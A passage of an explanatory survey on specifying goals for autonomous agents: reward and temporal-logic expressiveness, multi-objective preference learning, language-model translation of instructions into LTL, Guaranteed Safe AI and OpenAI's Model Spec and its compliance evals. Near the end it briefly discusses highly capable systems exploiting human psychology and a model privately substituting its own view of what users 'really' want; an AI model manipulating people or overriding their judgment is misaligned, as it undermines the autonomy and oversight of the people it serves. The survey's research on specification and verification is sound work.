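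R6, "use the same corridor on every trip", therefore has a solution even if the state records only the robot's position. Suppose the robot starts in the mail room and the discount factor is again 0.9. The first reward is 0.9 for going north from the mail room and −1 for going north from the offices. The second reward is the negative of the first, so requiring both returns to be at least 0 forces both to be exactly 0. Always going north gives 0, because each −1 comes one step after a 0.9 and the extra discount makes them cancel. Always going south also gives 0. The two policies that switch corridors give 4.7 and −4.7 on the first reward, so each violates one of the bounds.

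But a robot that tosses a coin before every trip also has an expected return of 0, and it often switches corridors. The bounds work only if the designer forbids random policies.

Miura's method also doesn't rank the acceptable policies or indicate how bad an unacceptable one is. The paper proves that suitable rewards exist but gives no algorithm for finding them.

### Learning several criteria from comparisons

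Designers often show people pairs of runs, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers instead of writing one by hand. The usual model assumes that each run has a single hidden score, so it can't represent the answer "I can't say, one is faster and the other is safer". Designers commonly discard such answers.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person comparing two runs answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. It uses all four answers as information. Each run has a hidden vector with one value per criterion, and the probability of each answer depends on the difference between the two vectors.

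The model gives each answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The score for "the first is better" is half the sum of the differences. The score for "incomparable" grows as the differences vary more between criteria. With one plausible choice of parameters, a run that is 4 points better on both speed and safety wins the comparison with probability 94%. If it is 4 points better on speed but 4 points worse on safety, the answer is "incomparable" with probability 98%.

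Drago and colleagues prove that such models are harder to fit than the usual one. Model fitting is easiest when the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the answers, is convex, because every local minimum is then a global one. Suppose one option changes from "much faster but much less safe" than another, through "equal", to "much slower but much safer". A sensible model predicts "incomparable" at both ends and "equally good" in the middle. The loss for the answer "incomparable" should therefore be low at both ends and high in the middle, but a convex function can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. Drago and colleagues show that no model with two or more criteria that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases has a convex loss for every answer.

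The method also requires the number of criteria in advance, and finding the smallest number that explains a given set of comparisons is NP-hard. Other recent methods avoid incomparable answers by asking about one criterion at a time or by telling the person which weights to use. Those questions are easier to learn from, but someone has to name the criteria or choose the weights first.

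## Seventeen forms of objective compared pair by pair

Most results on expressiveness compare one alternative with Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen forms of objective with one another. They applied the inclusion definition of expressiveness to orderings of stationary policies, including random ones, in finite environments.

There are 17² = 289 ordered pairs, counting each form paired with itself, and the paper settles all of them. The first form is at least as expressive as the second in 141 pairs, but not in the other 148. Thirteen counterexamples, none with more than four states, are enough to prove all the negative results, because the rest follow by transitivity.

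### The diagram

When equivalent forms share a row, there are eleven levels of expressiveness. An occupancy measure appears in two rows and records how often a policy makes each transition.

| Form of objective | How it ranks policies | What else it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted return | – |
| Average reward | Expected reward per step in the long run | – |
| LTL | Probability of satisfying a formula | – |
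| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with a finite memory | Markov reward |
| Run score (3 forms) | Expected value of any function of the run, of its return, or of several returns | The four rows above |
| Regularised reward | Expected return minus a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities | Markov reward |
| Function of one expected return | Any function of that number | Markov reward |
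| Function of several expected returns (3 forms) | Any function of those numbers, of the occupancy measure, or of the probabilities of all runs | All seven rows above |
| Ordering of several expected returns (3 forms) | Any ordering of those same three things | All eight rows above |
| Policy score | Any number for each policy | The first eight rows |
| Policy ordering | Any ordering | Everything |

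Average reward, LTL, reward machines, regularised reward and functions of one expected return are mutually incomparable, meaning that for any two of them, each can produce an ordering that the other can't. A designer who chooses one of the five therefore gives up some orderings that the others can produce.

### Zeros and ones, beginnings and limits

Suppose an environment has one state and three actions, and three policies each repeat a different action forever. A Markov reward of 1, 0 and −1 for the three actions ranks the policies strictly. An LTL formula can't, because each policy produces a single run and the formula gives that run either 0 or 1, so at least two policies must tie. If runs are random, LTL can strictly rank more than two policies, since they may satisfy the formula with different probabilities, such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2.

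Average reward does not depend on any finite initial part of a run. If two routes lead to a depot where the robot then stays forever, they have the same average reward, even if only one passes through room A. The formula F A and a Markov reward for entering room A both distinguish the routes.

A designer may also want an objective that ignores the beginning. Suppose a robot takes corridor A or B to the depot and then either stays there or keeps making trips. Someone who cares only about the long run is indifferent between the corridors if the robot stays, but prefers the better corridor, A, if it keeps making trips. Average reward can express these preferences, but Markov and regularised rewards can't, because the indifference requires equal rewards for the two corridors and the preference requires a higher reward for A.

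Reward machines differ from LTL and average reward in how they respond to small changes in a policy. Suppose a robot at the top of the stairs enters the stairwell with probability α at each step and, once inside, never comes out. It satisfies R1 (never enter the stairwell) with probability 1 if α is 0, but with probability 0 if α is any higher, because it eventually enters. Under LTL, a robot with α = 0.001 therefore scores the same as one that enters immediately, and the same can happen under average reward.

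If the reward is 1 for every step that begins outside the stairwell and γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 10 for α = 0, 9.91 for α = 0.001 and 1 for α = 1. Other rewards would give different numbers, but the return always approaches its value at α = 0 as α shrinks, because discounting gives distant events almost no weight. Reward machines also discount, so their memory doesn't help. Which ranking is better depends on what the manager wants. If the robot will be in service for only 100 steps, the difference between α = 0.001 and α = 1 matters.

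### Goals that no run score expresses

Markov reward, average reward, LTL and reward machines all give each run a number and take the expected value. Some goals can't be expressed this way, whatever numbers the designer chooses.

Suppose a robot's first action leads to run A or run B, and the manager wants A with probability at least one half but doesn't care about any increase beyond that. Always choosing A is acceptable and always choosing B is not, so a run score f needs f(A) > f(B). But tossing a fair coin is exactly as good as always choosing A, so

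$$f(A) = \tfrac12 f(A) + \tfrac12 f(B),$$

which implies f(A) = f(B). A function of the expected return has no such difficulty. The designer gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, and scores a policy 1 if its expected return is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. R7's limit of 5% late deliveries has the same form if it applies to the average over all runs.

Regularised reward can express preferences about randomness. If runs A and B are equally good, a penalty for randomness ranks always producing A and always producing B above tossing a coin between them. Under a run score, all three policies tie, because the coin toss gets the average of two equal scores. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a common training method, instead gives a bonus for randomness.

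Subramani and colleagues use an absolute value to express the two-state task that no Markov reward can express. An absolute value also works for R6 (use the same corridor on every trip). The robot gets 1 for going north and −1 for going south, and its score is the absolute value of its expected return. If it starts in the mail room and γ is 0.9, always going north and always going south both score 10. Alternating between the corridors scores 0.53, and tossing a coin before each trip scores 0, but the coin-tossing robot satisfied Miura's pair of bounds. Optimising this objective takes two ordinary training runs, one that maximises the reward and one that minimises it.

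A single expected return still loses information. Suppose a robot chooses one of three rooms at each step, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for rooms A, B and C. Always choosing B has the same expected return as choosing among all three at random, so no function of that return can distinguish the two policies. Changing the rooms' rewards doesn't help. One of the three always lies between the other two or equals one of them, so some policy that skips a room has the same expected return as one that visits all three. The formula F A ∧ F B ∧ F C does distinguish the two policies, and so does a reward machine that gives a reward once the robot has visited all three rooms.

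### Three equivalences

The three kinds of run score are equally expressive because a return can encode an entire run. Suppose an environment has ten possible transitions, with rewards 0 to 9, and γ is 0.01. If a run begins with the transitions whose rewards are 3, 1 and 4, its return begins 3.0104, so the digits identify the transitions in order. A function of the return can therefore assign each run any value the designer wants. In general, this works whenever γ is less than one divided by the number of transitions.

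The encoding is useless in practice because a standard 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits, enough for eight steps here, and because the function has to contain the whole goal. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that with realistic precision, functions of the run would probably be more expressive than functions of its return.

The other two equivalences rely on occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure m extends its discounted visit count ρ to include the next state, so it has one entry for each transition. If the entries for leaving the mail room add up to 3 for going north and 1 for going south, a stationary policy goes north there 75% of the time. The occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy visits, and therefore the probabilities of all runs. So a function of the occupancy measure can express exactly what a function of those probabilities can.

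To match them, a designer who works with expected returns can use one reward function per transition, which gives a reward of 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. Its expected return is the corresponding entry of m. With 20 states and four actions, this makes 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 reward functions, but 80 are enough, one for each pair of state and action, because the environment's transition probabilities determine how each count divides among the next states. People usually specify far fewer than 80 criteria.

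The third equivalence replaces functions with orderings and has the same proof. Orderings can also express strict priority. Suppose a policy takes one desirable action with probability p and another with probability q, and the designer ranks policies by p and uses q only to break ties. Debreu's argument shows that no numerical score produces this ordering, so even policy scores can't express it. The example requires random policies because a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and a numerical score can reproduce this ordering on any finite set.

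Unlike orderings of expected returns, policy scores can express a preference between two policies that differ only in how they act in a state neither ever reaches.

### What depends on the definitions

The results allow any combining function. A strictly increasing function of one expected return leaves the ordering unchanged, so it adds no expressiveness to Markov reward. With one return, all the extra expressiveness comes from functions that are flat or decreasing somewhere, such as the threshold and the absolute value. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with continuous, monotonic or computable functions and with a cap on the number of rewards.

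In this comparison, the designer may write a new specification for each environment, so LTL can handle R4 (always be able to get back to the charger) with a formula that forbids the dead ends of one particular building. A reward machine can also use a million states without penalty.

Each specification uses one constant discount factor. Pitis's cliff example shows that letting the factor vary from step to step would allow Markov reward to express more orderings. It still couldn't express the two-state task, because any combination of optimal actions would still be optimal.

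Finally, all seventeen forms rank every pair of policies, so R7's unresolved trade-off between time and energy is outside the comparison altogether.

Subramani and colleagues also raise a doubt about the upper part of their diagram. If an environment has finitely many possible runs, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to the probabilities of those runs, so any ordering of them that no run score can produce must violate the continuity or independence axiom. Someone who accepts both axioms has little reason to use anything more expressive than a run score. But the axioms exclude some ordinary goals, such as a limit on the share of late deliveries, which violates independence.

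### The cost of optimisation

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive forms are intractable in general, but they don't study this. Recent work deals with restricted versions. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) classifies objectives by their form as functions of the occupancy measure. Ordinary expected return is linear, while maximum-entropy learning is a nonlinear problem in the convex class. A wider class, general-utility reinforcement learning, allows any differentiable function. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the objective as a cost to minimise over occupancy measures. The threshold at one half is not differentiable, so gradient-based methods don't directly apply to it.

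Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority, if every priority level has discount factors below 1, one deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, as with Markov reward. With constraints such as R7's limit, the best policy may need randomness and may depend on where the robot starts. The paper's main example ranks policies first by the probability of avoiding a disaster and then by reward. That probability isn't discounted, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the example when tasks never end. The paper offers no new algorithm.

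### Policies that use history

When policies can depend on history, all the negative results still hold, but some of the positive results fail. The negative results hold because if one form can produce an ordering of stationary policies that a second form can't, the second form also can't match the first form's ordering of a larger set that includes those policies.

Suppose one robot tosses a coin in the morning and uses the same corridor all day, while another tosses a coin before every trip. Both use each corridor with probability one half on every trip, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same expected return under every Markov reward. No function or ordering of those returns can distinguish them. The absolute-value objective for R6 gives both robots 0, although the first never changes corridors during the day. A reward machine that records the last corridor and penalises changes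 distinguishes them.

Reward machines are near the bottom of the original diagram, yet here they express something that forms near the top can't. The equivalences based on occupancy measures also no longer hold, because the probabilities of whole runs still differ between the two robots.

Subramani and colleagues say that run scores can still express average reward when policies use history, but their proof assumes that the average settles down on every run. Suppose a robot earns 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on. Its average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Kazemi and colleagues define average reward by the limit inferior, the lowest level that the expected average keeps approaching, which is one third here. A second robot that earns 0 whenever the first earns 1, and vice versa, also gets one third. A third robot tosses a coin at the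 start to choose which of the two to imitate. Its expected reward is one half at every step, so its average reward is one half. But a run score that gives the first two robots the same value must also give that value to the third, so run scores can't express average reward under this definition.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem about Markov reward allows history-dependent policies, as Abel and Ho point out, but it covers only one of the seventeen forms. For tasks of a fixed length, another approach is to treat each history as a separate state. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses such a model, in which each history-dependent policy corresponds to exactly one stationary policy. With 20 states and four actions, there can be more than 10¹⁹ histories of ten steps. The larger model also changes the comparison, because a Markov reward on histories can depend on everything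 that has happened and is therefore as expressive as any run score.

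## An instruction in English: translating it into a formula

Most people who instruct a robot don't write formulas. Suppose a security guard tells the delivery robot: "After an alarm, do not open the door until someone has checked the room." Three propositions are enough for a first translation. *Alarm* is true when an alarm sounds, *open* when the robot opens the door, and *check* when someone finishes checking the room. At least two LTL formulas fit the sentence:

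$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{alarm} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{open}\;\mathsf{U}\;\mathit{check})) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathsf{G}(\mathit{alarm} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{open}\;\mathsf{W}\;\mathit{check})).$$

U (until) requires the check to happen, while W (weak until) does not. Suppose an alarm sounds at moment 1, nobody ever checks the room, and the door stays shut forever. This run violates the formula with U and satisfies the one with W.

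If only people can check the room, the robot can guarantee only the second formula, as with the rule against booking travel before the budget is approved. If the robot can check the room itself, perhaps with a camera, only the first formula requires it to do so after an alarm. The guard may want a check after every alarm without making the robot responsible for it, but that isn't clear from the sentence.

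It also doesn't settle whether the robot may open the door at the very moment the check ends. Both formulas allow this, but a third version forbids it:

| After the alarm | ¬open U check | ¬open W check | ¬open W (check ∧ ¬open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone checks, then the door opens | True | True | True |
| Nobody checks, the door stays shut | False | True | True |
| The check ends as the door opens | True | True | False |
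| The door opens, then someone checks | False | False | False |

The propositions can be ambiguous too. "Has checked" could describe a fact that stays true forever after the first check. If the formula uses that proposition instead of *check*, and someone checks on Monday, the robot may open the door right after Tuesday's alarm.

### How well language models translate

An early language-model tool, nl2spec (2023), translated a sentence phrase by phrase so that the user could correct individual pieces. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, point out that nl2spec's evaluation accepted only the reading an expert had in mind, so a sensible alternative reading of an ambiguous sentence counted as an error.

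*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) divides the task into three steps: replacing phrases with placeholders, translating the simplified sentence, and linking the placeholders to propositions about a particular environment. Three systems, including nl2spec, did well on the first two steps but poorly on the third. Over all three steps, they got between 26% and 60% of the formulas right.

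The newest large models do much better on some benchmarks. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra along with smaller models that can run on a robot. A formula counted as correct only if a program found it equivalent to the reference formula.

| Instructions | Number | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Best fine-tuned small language model | Schön and colleagues' translator |
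|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting places and handling objects | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shapes | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 83.6% | 95.4% |

Their own translator has only 421 million parameters and chooses symbols from a list instead of generating text. It builds nested formulas in rounds, starting with one empty position and choosing a symbol for every open position in each round. For the guard's instruction, it could choose G, then →, then *alarm* and an until operator, then ¬ and *check*, and finally *open*. The list contains both U and W, so the choice between them in the third round determines whether the check has to happen.

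Every formula built this way is well-formed, but it may still have the wrong meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report that 93.7% of their system's formulas were well-formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended one. General-purpose models from 2024 reached 7% to 15% on the same test.

For the other two benchmarks, Schön and colleagues use a faster version that fills in a fixed catalogue of patterns. This catalogue is itself a goal language, but a less expressive one than LTL. It can't express four of the 678 reference formulas, including one that forbids the robot from picking up a certain bottle at a certain house. Its pattern for "avoid this until that" uses U, whereas a well-known catalogue that Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published in 1999 uses W. The guard's sentence would get a different formula from each catalogue.

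Benchmarks can hide this ambiguity. The sentences with nested formulas come from a dataset in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated the formulas first and turned them into English with templates, so φ U ψ became "φ holds until ψ holds". Each sentence therefore has one correct formula, unlike the guard's sentence, which didn't start as a formula.

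Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used 15 requirements from real software documents instead. Six models translated each requirement five times, and the researchers graded all 450 formulas by hand. On the first try, accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. The requirements with a clear "until" structure were among the easiest, with 97% and 100% correct. But Newcomb and Ochoa explain "a U b" as meaning that a is true "at least until b becomes true", which leaves open whether b has to happen, so the high scores don't show that the models can tell the two readings apart.

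The hardest requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions, e and h. Only 17% of the attempts were correct. With a for an automatic mode and p for "override is permitted", GPT-5 mini wrote

$$\mathsf{G}((a \land \neg e \land \neg h) \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,p).$$

This formula requires the system to permit override when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid override when one of them does, so a system that always permits override satisfies it. The exception needs a separate clause, such as G ((e ∨ h) → ¬p).

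The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and formulating propositions badly (29). Another 23 formulas allowed runs that violate the requirement. Only two formulas had incorrect syntax, so an automatic syntax check would have caught almost none of the errors.

Signal temporal logic adds numbers and time bounds, which introduce other errors. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, examined 75 incorrect formulas by GPT-5.4. In 40% of them, the model had invented an event, for example by translating "rises above" as the moment of crossing a threshold when the requirement only meant being above it. In about a third it got numbers or units wrong, and in about a third it confused signal names.

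A translator could also return several formulas and let the user choose. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a small test in which ChatGPT had to list all the readings of five ambiguous sentences. Eleven of its 14 formulas matched a legitimate reading, and most of the errors attached a condition to the wrong time. Since guards can't be expected to compare formulas, a program can search for a run that satisfies one formula and violates another. The robot could then ask the guard about that run: "If nobody checks the room and I keep the door shut, is that all right?"

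### Who supplies the propositions

Even a perfect translator needs propositions that someone or something can test. A sensor can detect whether the door is open, but it is harder to detect whether someone has checked the room, since a badge reader also registers a person who only came in to fetch a jacket.

"Never cause harm" has the simplest temporal structure, the invariant G ¬harm, but there is no agreed test for whether a state contains harm. People may disagree about whether a late delivery of medicine harms a patient who recovers anyway. Consent raises a similar problem. Two people can sign the same form, one after understanding it and the other under pressure, and no formula can distinguish the two cases if the only proposition is "signed".

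Engineers often replace such words with something measurable, such as the distance of 0.5 m from people in R5. This helps prevent collisions, but a robot can satisfy R5 while blocking a fire exit.

Comparing two formulas mechanically requires them to use the same propositions. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), the propositions came from each request rather than from a fixed model, so a correct translation could use different names from the reference. The study therefore used a language model to judge whether two non-identical formulas had the same meaning.

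### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose an approach that depends on such specifications and has three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or other quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The patrolling robot's map, formula and synthesis algorithm were simple versions of these parts. Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for highly capable, autonomous systems.

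Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on analysing specific threats. Moving the problem can still help, because people who understand the terms of an explicit specification can read and dispute it more easily than a neural network's weights.

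In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that we should be very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can limit the probability of harm. This answers the charge of perfectionism but doesn't help define the propositions, because "the probability of harm is below one in a million" requires the same test for harm as "harm never happens".

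A later defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, led to a dispute about manipulation. Supporters see the approach as a way to use systems that may be too good at exploiting human psychology for people to interact with directly. A critic in the comments asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation, and how much economically valuable work would remain if these systems were limited to tasks with formally checkable answers. That limit seems a reasonable way to avoid having to define manipulation formally, but it makes the proposal much narrower.

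Since then, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has included guaranteed safety by design among its research priorities, while noting that suitable world models are still hard to construct. It also gives an example of knowledge that is hard to state formally. A physicist who discovers a rocket-steering algorithm can typically program it, but can't program the exact image processing by which they recognise their mother, even though the proposition "this is my mother" has a clear meaning.

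*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a program can formally analyse. It cites recent work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error and guarantee that a new policy was a safe improvement on the old one. Together with better translation, this work makes parts of the proposal more practical than they were in 2024, but it doesn't provide a test for harm or consent.

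### A goal that stays in ordinary language

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, uses such words without defining them formally. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

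Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who confides a pregnancy to ChatGPT in one conversation and, in another, asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The model should write the message without mentioning the pregnancy. A formula could forbid mentioning it, but someone would have to foresee that particular secret. A quantified formula could cover everything private, but it would need a test for what counts as private. Any reader who already understands privacy can understand the rule from a sentence in ordinary language.

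Ordinary language can also convey an instruction's purpose. Suppose that after an alarm, someone behind the door calls for help. All three formulas for the guard's instruction forbid the robot from opening the door before a check. A model that understands the purpose can see that the guard probably didn't foresee this situation, and call the guard at once.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated. The passage also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces people's judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

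An instruction in ordinary language doesn't have a fixed meaning. Two people, or two versions of a model, can read "act with care" differently, whereas an LTL formula with defined propositions is true or false of a run no matter who evaluates it. Examples can narrow an instruction's meaning, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases.

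It also cannot be checked mechanically. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measured compliance with an earlier version. Researchers wrote 596 short test conversations with the help of language models. In one, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and a user then asks for three. The correct response is one haiku. Each conversation has a short rubric explaining what counts as compliance.

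GPT-5 Thinking then grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. To validate the rubrics, the researchers compared the grader's verdicts with human ones. When these differed, they had to work out whether the rubric, the grader or the human was wrong. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight cases by importance or frequency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the revised Spec.

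One system can use both approaches. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), language models label whether individual propositions hold, and formal methods handle the temporal constraints. The models labelled the propositions very accurately. For the guard's instruction, a language model could judge whether someone who only glanced through the window has checked the room, while a program makes sure the door stays shut until the room has been checked. The formula then fixes the order of events, but what counts as "checked" still depends on the model.
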